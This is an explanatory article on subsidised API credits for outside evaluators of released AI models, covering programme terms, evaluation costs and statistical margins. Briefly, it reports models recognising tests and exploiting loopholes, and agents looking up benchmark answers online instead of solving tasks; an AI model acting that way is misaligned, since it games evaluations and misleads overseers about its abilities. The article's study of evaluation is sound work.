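# Subsidised access for independent evaluators of released AI models

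## What subsidised access is and how it differs from paid evaluation

Subsidised access lets outsiders study or test a released AI model for less than the public price. The subsidy comes from a public body or from the model's developer, the company that trained the model and controls access to it. The best-known models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on computers that their developers own or rent, and outsiders cannot download them. A university group that wants to know whether Claude treats job applicants differently depending on their names therefore has to send its questions to Anthropic's service and pay for every answer, unless someone else covers the bill.

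The subsidy is usually given as API credits, which are prepaid use of the model, charged at the listed prices. Most grants are small, but they still mean that a company is funding scrutiny of its own product, so their terms and effects matter.

### Testing a released model through an API

An API (application programming interface) lets a program send requests to a model, without a person typing into a chat window. An evaluator writes a set of questions or tasks, and a short script sends them to the developer's computers and saves the replies. The evaluator then scores the replies by hand, with an answer key or with a second model. Because a model can reply differently to the same request, careful evaluators repeat each task, and each attempt is called a run. The evaluator sees only the text that goes in and the text that comes out, which researchers call black-box access. Most outside evaluators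 get nothing more, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which surveyed the field as of December 2025.

Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of a word in English, and they count both the request and the reply. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, 2022) estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, had used at most 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each and received replies of about the same length. At OpenAI's price of $0.06 per thousand tokens, those 400,000 tokens would cost about $24. Testing an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, costs far more. The agent may have to reread its earlier steps at each new one, so a single run can use more tokens than that whole study did.

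Developers also set rate limits, which cap the number of requests or tokens an account can send in a given period. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) points out that evaluators often need to send a model many automated queries, which can push them towards more expensive commercial plans with higher limits. Credits alone do not raise the cap. Under OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, a recipient who reaches the limit has to request an increase separately.

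### First-, second- and third-party evaluation

In first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model. Microsoft, for example, has an internal AI red team that attacks the company's systems to find faults. The team's leader described this work at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

In second-party evaluation, the developer invites or hires outsiders and sets the terms. OpenAI recruits outside specialists into its Red Teaming Network this way. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers expect strict confidentiality from such testers.

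Third-party evaluation is testing by outsiders who choose their own questions and don't need approval for their findings. One group of researchers used ordinary commercial accounts to check whether Midjourney, an image generator, would produce material that might infringe copyright. The company closed several of the accounts without a refund. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supports tolerating such uninvited testing because outside experts bring independence, speed, and knowledge and methods that the developer's staff lack.

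These terms are not used consistently. At the Stanford workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI counted the Red Teaming Network among the company's third-party evaluations, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses "third-party assessments" for work that its member firms arrange. When the phrase appears in a company's document, it helps to check who chose the tester and the questions.

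Subsidised access fits the scheme awkwardly. A recipient of credits usually chooses the question and writes up the result, as a third-party evaluator would, but the developer chooses the recipient and can close the account. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) bases the distinction on who can take the resource away. It codes evaluation teams with a philanthropic grant as controlling their own resources for as long as the grant lasts, and teams on provider credits as controlling them only in part.

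### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

Subsidised access in the strict sense means credits for studying the model itself. OpenAI gives credits, up to $1,000 per application, for research on the responsible deployment of AI, its risks and its effects on society. Anthropic runs a similar scheme for work on AI safety and alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend). Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* rules out free credits for other fields of research. Both schemes cover only publicly available models.

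Some credits and subscriptions are for research in other sciences, where the model is a tool for studying something else, such as a protein or a theorem. In July 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which is to give 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free use of its best models by the end of 2027, starting with 10,000. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes the programme as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, each participant gets roughly the equivalent of a $200-a-month subscription for a year. The offer covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex rather than API credits, so it poorly suits someone who needs to put ten thousand identical questions to a fixed version of a model. Axios also noted that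 the programme is not aimed at people who study AI itself, many of whom want access to a model's internal workings and training data.

Anthropic launched its counterpart, AI for Science, in spring 2025, with API credits mainly for biology. Awards were initially up to $20,000 over six months. In the second half of 2026 Anthropic opened the programme to other sciences, raised the ceiling to $50,000 per project, and added 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists. The new ceiling is fifty times the company's standard grant for studying Claude. Some of that gap may be because the programme is meant for compute-heavy projects, but it still means that the larger individual grants go to scientific work rather than to the study of Claude.

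The two kinds of credit are not interchangeable, even when the amount would be enough for an evaluator. Under the AI for Science rules of February 2026, Anthropic may train its models on everything recipients send and receive with the credits. A chemist may not mind this, but an evaluator who ran a secret set of test questions on those terms could find the next model already trained on them. OpenAI, by contrast, does not train on its academic participants' data by default. Both companies have a commercial interest in which tools scientists get used to. Engadget's *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* suggested that fields that come to depend on OpenAI's tools could later bring it paying customers.

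In a paid evaluation, the developer pays the evaluator for the work and provides access to the model as part of the job. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluations that developers only opt into from those they commission and pay for. They argue that the developer controls the terms in both cases, but that the risks differ. An opt-in evaluation can come with limits on what the evaluator may report, while a fee can create a conflict of interest, where the evaluator stands to gain or lose depending on what it finds.

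API credits create a weaker form of that conflict. An evaluation company needs its fees to stay in business, whereas credits can't pay for rent or salaries, and a researcher who loses them can in principle buy the same access at the public price. Still, a research group that has relied on free credits for several years has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that issues them, and a group without other funds may be unable to pay the public price.

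Unlike subsidised access to released models, pre-release access lets evaluators test a model before launch. The UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, obtained voluntary agreements for such testing from five large companies in 2023. Harrington and Vermeulen recount that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later released new models without giving it access. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with privileges close to those of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over what these evaluators may publish began almost immediately. Ordinary credits do not provide pre-release access, since Anthropic reserves its non-public models for a few separate testing partnerships.

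An evaluator who has only credits therefore gets access when the public does, too late to influence the decision to release. Testing after release is still useful. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed until after launch. Models can recognise tests after launch too, but by then many more people can test them, with more time and on the product the public uses.

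The four arrangements can overlap. For example, Anthropic's 2026 partnership with the consulting firm Accenture grew out of the promise to embed evaluators before release, and Kalkar and colleagues count it among the evaluations that companies commission and pay for.

The recipients differ as well. Academics often have no budget for API bills, so free credits can determine whether they run a study. Non-profit evaluators, such as the Californian research group METR, test models as their main work and depend on a reputation for independence, which money from a developer could damage. Commercial testing companies sell evaluations, so free access lowers their costs. OpenAI restricts its research credits to people at academic institutions or other research organisations and to non-profits that do research, so it is unclear whether a company that tests models for profit would qualify.

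### How the schemes came about

OpenAI announced its API for GPT-3 in June 2020, and within two years dozens of research papers had used it. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw that academics would increasingly study models available to them only through an API. They proposed that the National AI Research Resource, a planned US government scheme to supply academics with computing power, should also let researchers use their allowance for access to companies' models. When the scheme began as a pilot in 2024, OpenAI donated $1.25 million in API credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and social effects.

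In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House to have outside experts test their models before release and to help third parties find and report vulnerabilities. Each company could decide how to do this. At that year's DEF CON, a hackers' convention, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models for a large public red-teaming event, with high rate limits and no bans for participants who entered forbidden prompts.

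Everyday research access was less generous. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) objected that the companies' researcher programmes had too little money, favoured applicants with connections and lacked independence from corporate interests. The complaint about connections was based on informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues rather than admissions data. The paper proposed a safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue, suspend or otherwise punish researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. In August 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen, with support from the Mozilla Foundation, made subsidised API access the first of their eight recommendations.

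Regulators have focused more on access and audits than on price. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that the code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice. In the United States, a July 2026 Illinois law requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. California followed in September with a system for recognising qualified evaluators, though it does not require developers to use them.

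### Two claims about cheaper access

Supporters of subsidies claim that cheaper access brings more and better scrutiny. Harrington and Vermeulen describe the cost of research as an inequitable barrier and expect subsidies to help researchers with few resources and to encourage outsiders to look for vulnerabilities. The claim depends on whether a lack of money is what holds those people back. If the obstacle is a rate limit, a shortage of staff or the fear of losing an account, another thousand dollars in credits will change little.

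Critics claim that subsidised evaluators' dependence on the developer weakens their scrutiny. Adan and colleagues argue that wider access can both bring more people into evaluation and entrench their dependence on whoever supplies the models. Even without censorship, a researcher who expects to need more credits may avoid findings that could put those credits at risk.

Masakhane, an African research community, translated two English-language tests into six African languages to make a benchmark called Uhura, and ran it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits, and several of the co-authors worked for OpenAI. Adan and colleagues rate the team's independence as partial, because it controlled the design and publication but the providers could have ended its access. Of the twelve African projects they examined, none got a higher rating through control over design alone.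 They acknowledge that this pattern is partly a result of their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

Uhura tested commercial models in languages that standard safety evaluations seldom cover. It is unknown whether the team could have done this without the credits, and Adan and colleagues do not report that OpenAI influenced the findings. A single case cannot settle whether subsidies lead to more evaluations or whether depending on a developer affects a team's findings. The first question requires comparing the number of evaluations before and after a fall in price, and the second requires comparing the findings of teams that depend on a developer with those of teams that do not.

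## Working out what an evaluation costs and how much of it a grant covers

An evaluator can estimate most of the bill in advance, because developers publish their prices and a short pilot shows how much text each run uses. The full cost is:

cost = tasks × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + grading + staff time

The number of runs is the number of tasks multiplied by the number of repeats, and the token counts are averages for one run. Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for its new model GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and tracks their prices. At those prices, a 400-token question with a 160-token answer costs 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 cents. Asking 1,000 such questions five times each costs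 $60.

A developer's credits cover only tokens for that developer's models. Grading and staff time can cost more than the tokens. Grading is nearly free when a program can check the answer, but expensive when a second model has to read long pieces of work. PaperBench, for example, tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, puts one pass with an agent built on OpenAI's o1 at about $8,000 in API fees, plus $1,320 for grading by the smaller o3-mini. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 for all 20.

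Credits do not cover staff time, which is needed even before the first run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, before the team built shared software for the job, setting up one agent test could take a person-week. At an assumed $50 an hour, that week costs $2,000. The work continues after set-up. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the upkeep of a public collection of more than 70 tests. Volunteers get five weeks to add a test, reviewers read logs by hand to catch broken tools, and someone has to repeat the manual checks whenever the code changes.

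### Why bills rise while prices fall

Agents are so expensive because they re-read earlier steps. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history sent with every request. The first request contains 2,000 tokens and the last contains 80,000, so the total input is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1.64 million tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, the input for a single run costs $16.40, and output is extra. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input.

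Prompt caching reduces this cost because the developer stores text it has already processed and charges less to read it again. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges 90% less for tokens read from the cache and 25% more for tokens written to it. In the example, the agent writes 80,000 tokens at $12.50 per million and re-reads 1.56 million at $1 per million, which comes to $2.56. Leaving caching out of a budget can therefore make it six times too high. Caching does not change the model's answers. Stored text expires, sometimes within minutes, so long pauses between steps raise the cost again.

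Reasoning models increase the output cost in the formula because they write out long working before they answer, and developers charge for that working as output. Cottier (2025) pointed out in a May 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, that these models perform better the more one spends on running them. An evaluator who wants to know what such a model can do at its best therefore has to pay for the long working.

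The price of a given level of ability falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combines model prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on three tests. Among the models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell about fivefold a year on a set of hard science questions and about twelvefold on competition mathematics. It also fell about fivefold on the third test, SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix faults in real software, but that estimate rests on 13 data points and its 90% confidence interval includes a rise in cost. Cottier had earlier given a much higher range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues say the gap is partly because they counted the extra tokens that newer models use, and partly because they left out the years before 2024, when prices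 may have fallen unusually fast.

Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends can hold at once. For example, if the price of computation falls tenfold but the next small gain in score takes a hundred times as much computation, testing the new top model costs ten times as much as testing the old one. Across all the models in the dataset, the cost of running a test stayed flat or rose.

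Someone studying a fixed ability, such as whether a model can summarise a medical record correctly, can wait a year and pay a fraction of the price, but someone who has to test the newest models can't. Cottier thought that thorough and timely testing of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year, and argued that without it society would have little warning, because an ability that is expensive today soon becomes cheap enough for many people to use.

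The price per token is a poor guide to either trend. GPT-6 Astra cost two and a half times as much per token as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents at about 60% of the cost, because it used fewer tokens than any other agent in the index.

### What $1,000 buys

An OpenAI research grant, capped at $1,000, can pay for a very large number of short questions. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) asked eight models to rule on loan applications, grade appeals and hospital triage, with and without an emotional plea from the applicant. The 16,564 calls, made in February 2026, used 9.4 million tokens and cost $5.35. They chose small or cheap models, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest in Anthropic's range at the time, accounted for half of the bill.

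Agent tests cost far more. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or about $1.84 a run at September 2025 prices. Nine models attempted nine tests, ranging from programming to airline customer service. Each run used about 115,000 tokens on average, roughly 200 times as many as a call in Chun and Elkins' study.

Costs vary widely around this average. One of the nine tests is GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that the most expensive GAIA result on the Leaderboard cost $2,829 before caching discounts, while the median was $140. The $2,829 paid for a full pass through all 165 questions, or about $17 each, though other writers quote it as the price of "a single GAIA run". The agent used in that pass, built on OpenAI's o3, got 28.5% of the questions right, while a different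 agent got 57.6% right for $1,686. By June 2026, a full pass cost $122 with GPT-5.5, $297 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $1,305 with a Claude 5 model, according to *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

The largest bill, $125,606, was for *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models 341 theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The 3,069 runs cost about $41 each on average. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, cost about $12 a run and proved 180 of the theorems, one fewer than Claude Fable 5.

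Fewer runs make the result less certain. If a model succeeds on a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At AutoformBench's average cost per run, $1,000 buys 24 runs. For a success rate near 50%, the margin is then 1.96 × √(0.25/24) = 0.20, or 20 percentage points either way. At the Leaderboard's average cost per run, $1,000 buys 543 runs, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/543) = 0.042, or about 4 points.

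| Basis for the price | Cost per run | Runs for $1,000 | Margin near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, average (2025) | $1.84 | 543 | ±4 points |
| AutoformBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (November 2026) | about $12 | about 85 | ±11 points |
| GAIA, costliest result on the Leaderboard | about $17 | 58 | ±13 points |
| AutoformBench, average of nine models (November 2026) | about $41 | 24 | ±20 points |

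With 24 runs, an observed success rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from 30% to 70%. That is enough to show that a model has some ability to prove advanced theorems, but not to tell two good models apart. Rare failures are a bigger problem for safety work. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 21% in 24 runs (1 − 0.99²⁴) and over 99% in 543 runs.

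Budgeting from average costs is also risky. In AutoformBench, a failed run cost about $57 and a successful one about $28, because an agent that cannot find a proof keeps trying. Failed runs accounted for 62% of spending. Arnal and colleagues capped each run at $200, and with that cap $1,000 guarantees only five runs. A $20 cap would guarantee 50, but it would measure only the share of theorems a model can prove within $20 per run, which may be well below the share it could prove with a higher cap.

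The margins in the table assume that every run is a different task. Repeating a task instead measures how much the model's results vary. Arnal and colleagues ran two of their models three times on 72 theorems, and for each model 69 of the 72 came out the same every time. On a test like that, money is better spent on new tasks than on repeats. Repeats matter much more on τ-bench, a customer-service test, where an agent's score fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. At eight runs per task, $1,000 covers 67 tasks at the Leaderboard's average cost and three at AutoformBench's.

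Abbas and colleagues recommend a pilot to decide how many repeats a test needs. The evaluator runs 100 tasks ten times each and compares the variation within tasks with the variation between them. If the variation within tasks is small, a few repeats are enough. The pilot costs a few dollars for short questions. For agents, its 1,000 runs would cost $1,840 at the Leaderboard's average, so the grant would run out before the evaluation began.

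### Ways to stretch a grant

The cheapest way to reduce the margin of error is to change the analysis. Suppose an evaluator splits $1,000 between two models at $1.84 a run, which pays for 271 tasks each. If the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, the margin of error on the difference between them is 8.4 points. Abbas and colleagues instead compare the models task by task on the same tasks, which removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others. If the models score about the same and disagree on one task in five, the margin falls to 1.96 × √(0.2/271), or 5.3 points, at no extra cost.

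Using fewer questions saves the most on question-and-answer tests. Researchers have cut MMLU, which has 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. On HELM, a large collection of language tests, they kept nearly the same ranking of models with 100 to 200 times less computation. Many questions are redundant because a model that gets one right nearly always gets the others right too.

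Agent tests have shrunk by much less. Ndzomga studied eight of them and proposed keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. A task's power to separate agents depends on p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving it, so a task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't help rank them. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, roughly a two- to threefold reduction. The savings are modest because agent tests often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, which leaves less redundancy to remove, and each remaining task still needs a long run. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, so earlier agents' results are a weaker guide to how a new agent will perform.

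Newer work suggests that some agent tests can shrink further. *cua-speedrun* (2026) looked for the smallest sets of tasks that preserve the ranking of agents that operate a computer through its screen. It cut one test from 295 tasks to 50 and another from 143 to 26, but it had to keep 52 of the 63 tasks in OSWorld2.

These methods preserve the ranking, but a safety evaluator often needs the score itself. Ndzomga advises against using the filter for claims about absolute ability. The filter also needs full results from at least five to ten earlier agents, and it can discard the tasks on which a new ability first appears. In AutoformBench, GPT-6 Astra proved 66 theorems that none of the other eight models could, so a filter built on those eight would have discarded all 66.

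A random sample avoids that bias, but its score estimates the full score with a wider margin of error. The evidence on how well random samples rank agents is mixed. Ndzomga found that the ranking from an unlucky draw could correlate only 0.54 with the full ranking, compared with 0.87 for the filter at its worst. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites other work in which random sampling performed well, particularly for systems with no track record. Contributors to Abbas and colleagues' collection often check a new test on a random subset, limited to $100 or to 10–20% of the data, and the maintainers acknowledge that this can miss rare but important cases.

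Another approach is to stop a run once its outcome is clear. Shi and colleagues trained a small program on records of earlier agents to predict whether a run would succeed, and ended the run when the prediction was confident enough. This cut the number of steps by 13% to 26% on three tests and changed each agent's score by only one or two points on average. Their best token reduction on SWE-bench Verified was about 30%. At the Leaderboard's price, that would raise the number of runs $1,000 buys from 543 to about 775 and narrow the margin of error from 4.2 to 3.5 points, though prediction errors would offset some of that gain. The method also suits tests of success better than tests of conduct, because an agent might have done something harmful after the point where the run was stopped.

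Batch discounts suit tests made up of many short, independent questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered half price for large batches of requests that can wait up to a day, which doubles the number of these questions a grant will cover. The discounts help little with tests of agents, because each step depends on the result of the one before. If every step waited a day, a 40-step run would take more than a month.

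Evaluators who save every reply can also correct their marking or use the old data to answer a new question without paying for the run again. Kapoor and colleagues published all of their logs, about 2.5 billion tokens, so that others could study them. They had used another model to search the logs and found agents looking up a test's answers online instead of solving the tasks. They also found that one scaffold had been leaking answers, but only after they had paid for its runs. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, has since built a common format for sharing such records.

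Old logs cover only the models, settings and questions that someone has already tried, so they don't help with a newly released model. Readers also have to trust whoever produced the logs. Publishing them can spoil the test, because the tasks and answers may end up in the training data of later models.

### Which evaluations money does not hold back

Short question-and-answer studies rarely need a subsidy. Chun and Elkins estimate that repeating all ten of their experiments would cost about $65. Their main experiment used roughly 6.7 million input tokens and 2.7 million output tokens, which would cost about $200 at GPT-6 Astra's prices, before any charge for reasoning. Most research groups could afford that, though a student or a volunteer might not. Studies of published logs cost even less because someone else has paid for the runs.

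For other evaluations, the obstacle is a lack of access that credits do not solve. Some test-makers keep their questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Abbas and colleagues report that they struggle to get results on these tests because there is no standard way to access them. Credits also do not let evaluators test a model before release or examine its internal workings.

Some evaluations cost far more than a small grant covers. Running PaperBench once costs about $9,500, including marking, and $1,000 would have paid for less than 1% of AutoformBench.

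A grant of that size matters most for mid-priced agent tests. In June 2026, one pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, depending on the model. A researcher with only a $1,000 grant could afford one pass, but not a second to check the result.

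## How existing programmes award credits, and to whom

The OpenAI and Anthropic schemes for people who study their models both normally give no more than $1,000 in credits. They differ more in whom they accept, how long they take and whether they reply to applicants.

### Applying to OpenAI and Anthropic

Applicants to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program need a research affiliation and must work in a country where OpenAI offers its API. They describe their research question and how they plan to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI says in its *Researcher Access Program application* that it encourages people early in their careers to apply and is particularly interested in those with little money or institutional support.

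The newer list of favoured topics includes alignment, fairness, misuse and the effects of AI on the economy. It omits interpretability (how a model works inside) and robustness (whether typing errors or changes in wording alter its behaviour), which were both listed on OpenAI's application portal as updated in February 2025. Omitting interpretability matters little, because API users cannot see inside the model. Robustness is a common subject for outside testing, and an applicant may now have to present it as a question about misuse or about how models cope with unfamiliar tasks.

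OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants receive their credits four to six weeks after the review ends. Someone who just misses a review may therefore wait about four and a half months. OpenAI may have released a newer model by then, but the credits would cover that too. OpenAI emails every applicant the result. Unused credits expire after 12 months, and OpenAI does not extend them or move them to a new university if the researcher changes jobs. Anyone who needs more has to apply again and report on progress so far.

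Anthropic publishes no rule about affiliation for its External Researcher Access Program, and the programme description does not list which safety and alignment topics the company considers a high priority. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month and usually gives $1,000 in credits, with more in "rare special cases". Members of a research programme share one account and one allocation. By contrast, according to Axios, each academic OpenAI selects for free ChatGPT access can invite four colleagues to join.

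Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month, and sometimes thousands in a single week. It does not notify unsuccessful applicants or explain its decisions, so those who hear nothing after the monthly review can assume they were rejected. It does not publish how many awards it makes, so applicants cannot work out their chances. Anthropic could hardly fund everyone, because 2,000 grants a month would be worth $24 million a year at list prices, although the tokens would cost it less to supply.

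Low odds make a small grant less attractive. If an application takes four hours and staff time costs $50 an hour, the applicant spends $200 to seek $1,000. In purely financial terms, applying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one in five. Anthropic suggests that researchers who cannot wait buy credits in the meantime, which helps only those who can afford them.

OpenAI also gives some organisations free tokens in return for their data, without requiring a research application. Under OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, an eligible account in the higher usage tiers can get a million free tokens a day on larger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and accounts in the two lowest tiers get a quarter of that. GPT-5.6 Sol's price is about $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so a million tokens of short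 questions and answers are worth about $8.60. An evaluator who used the full million every day would receive more than $1,000 in free use in four months.

OpenAI may use the shared text to evaluate and train later models, which puts secret test questions at the same risk as Anthropic's AI for Science rules do. The offer also excludes tool use, which rules out most tests of agents.

### What the other developers offer

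Google's Gemini Academic Program gives credits and higher rate limits to faculty, staff and PhD students in supported countries. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* puts evaluations and benchmarks first among its preferred subjects. One research team quoted there had tested whether pop-up windows distract Gemini while it operates a computer. Google reviews applications monthly but does not say how much credit it awards, and it may withdraw credits at its discretion. A copy of the programme description kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026) shows Google still offered the programme in June.

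Google has a separate scheme for its cloud computing service. Under its *Application guidelines*, academics submit a research proposal and a cost estimate, and Google promises a decision in six to eight weeks.

Microsoft has closed its main programme of this kind. *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* describes the programme, which gave academics access to leading models through Azure, the company's cloud service. One round, for US universities that serve minority students, offered $20,000 in Azure credits and $50,000 in unrestricted money, according to Microsoft's *Accelerate Foundation Models Research Program* (2024). The money could pay for staff time, but the credits could not. Applicants had to write only a two-page proposal.

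The successor has twelve projects, each pairing a university academic with a Microsoft researcher. Eight of the universities listed in Microsoft's *Agentic AI Research and Innovation* are in the United States, and the others are in Germany, India, Singapore and Spain. Some projects concern safety, such as one at Stanford on the risks that arise when several agents work together. But because every project includes a Microsoft employee, the initiative is closer to joint research than to support for independent evaluation.

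Cohere, a Canadian developer, accepts applications to its *Catalyst Grant Program* at any time from academics and civic organisations. The programme emphasises education, healthcare and climate change, but also covers bias, false statements and adversarial testing. Recipients can share their credits with collaborators at other institutions and can ask for more by email. Safety researchers must send Cohere their results at least four weeks before publication.

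API subsidies have only recently become relevant to Meta's models. Researchers could download the Llama models, so Harrington and Vermeulen left Llama 2 out of their 2024 survey. In July 2026 Meta began charging for API access to Muse Spark 1.1, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. New accounts get $20 in free credits (Quartz, 2026), which pays for about 17,000 questions of 400 tokens with 160-token answers, excluding any charge for reasoning. The credit would cover a sizeable question-and-answer study but not a serious test of agents.

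Meta also runs the *Open Innovation AI Research Community* for professors at accredited universities anywhere in the world, and encourages applications from the Global South. It offers workshops and collaboration, with no mention of API credits.

The free credits advertised by xAI, the developer of Grok, are a sales promotion. Customers who buy access to data from the social network X can get up to 20% of their spending back as credits for xAI's models, according to X. Otherwise, users pay in advance or by monthly invoice, according to xAI's *Key Information*. Mistral, a French developer, lets anyone use its API for free on an "Experiment" plan. Mistral's *How can I try the API for free with the Experiment plan?* states that frontier models are available only on the paid plan and that Mistral may train on requests sent under the free one. Mistral's education discount applies to its chat subscription,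 according to *I'm a student or a teacher, am I eligible for a discount?*, so it does not help with automated testing.

| Developer and offer | Who can get it | What it provides | Decision | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Researcher Access Program | Researchers at institutions and research non-profits in supported countries | Up to $1,000 | Quarterly, with an email reply | 12 months |
| Anthropic, External Researcher Access Program | Safety and alignment researchers in supported countries | Usually $1,000 | Monthly; no reply means no | Not stated |
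| Google, Gemini Academic Program | Academics, including PhD students, in supported countries | Credits and higher rate limits; amount not stated | Monthly | Not stated; Google can withdraw credits |
| Microsoft, Agentic AI Research and Innovation | Twelve academics paired with Microsoft researchers | Joint research; amount not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cohere, Catalyst Grants | Academics and civic organisations | Credits; amount not stated | Rolling | Not stated |
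| Meta, new API accounts | New customers | $20 | No research application | Not stated |
| xAI, credits with X purchases | Customers of the X API | Up to 20% of spending | No research application | Not stated |
| Mistral, Experiment plan | Anyone | Free use, without frontier models | Immediate | Not stated |

### Public allocation in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main example of a public body distributing companies' credits. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, started the NAIRR pilot in January 2024 with, by its own count, 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the partners.

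OpenAI's $1.25 million donation would pay for 1,250 grants of $1,000. Microsoft gave $20 million in cloud credits, which recipients could spend on computing or on models such as GPT-4. Anthropic also gave API credits, but Harrington and Vermeulen found that these were not for research on model safety, so an academic who wanted free credits to test Claude's safety still had to ask Anthropic.

Researchers in the United States apply through the NSF by describing themselves and their project. According to Washington University, the scheme's proposals are reviewed monthly and its awards last 12 months. Newcomers can use small "startup" allocations to run benchmarks and test their code before they write a full proposal. UCR Research Computing's February 2026 guide, *KB008*, listed OpenAI and Anthropic credits among the available resources.

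NAIRR can also support work that API credits cannot. A Northeastern University project, described in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, uses a supercomputer to let researchers study the internal computations of language models.

The donors kept some influence over what the pilot funded. In August 2025 Microsoft offered up to three NAIRR projects as much as $3.5 million each in Azure credits. It welcomed all proposals but was particularly interested in three areas, including drug discovery, according to UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025). One project could receive almost three times as much as OpenAI had given the pilot for all its safety and evaluation work.

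The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reported in September that NAIRR was becoming a permanent part of the NSF's research infrastructure. Bruch (2026) announced in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run a new operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years.

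That money is for setting up and running the centre. NSF expects private companies to keep supplying some of the resources, so access to commercial models will probably still depend on what developers choose to give. No law formally establishes NAIRR, although MeriTalk reported that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill earlier in 2026 to do so.

### What commercial testers receive

Artificial Analysis and Arena, which ranks models by asking users to pick the better of two answers, fit poorly into these programmes because they test models as a business. Google accepts only academics, Cohere requires a public benefit or open science, NAIRR serves researchers and educators, and it is unclear whether such companies are eligible under OpenAI's rules.

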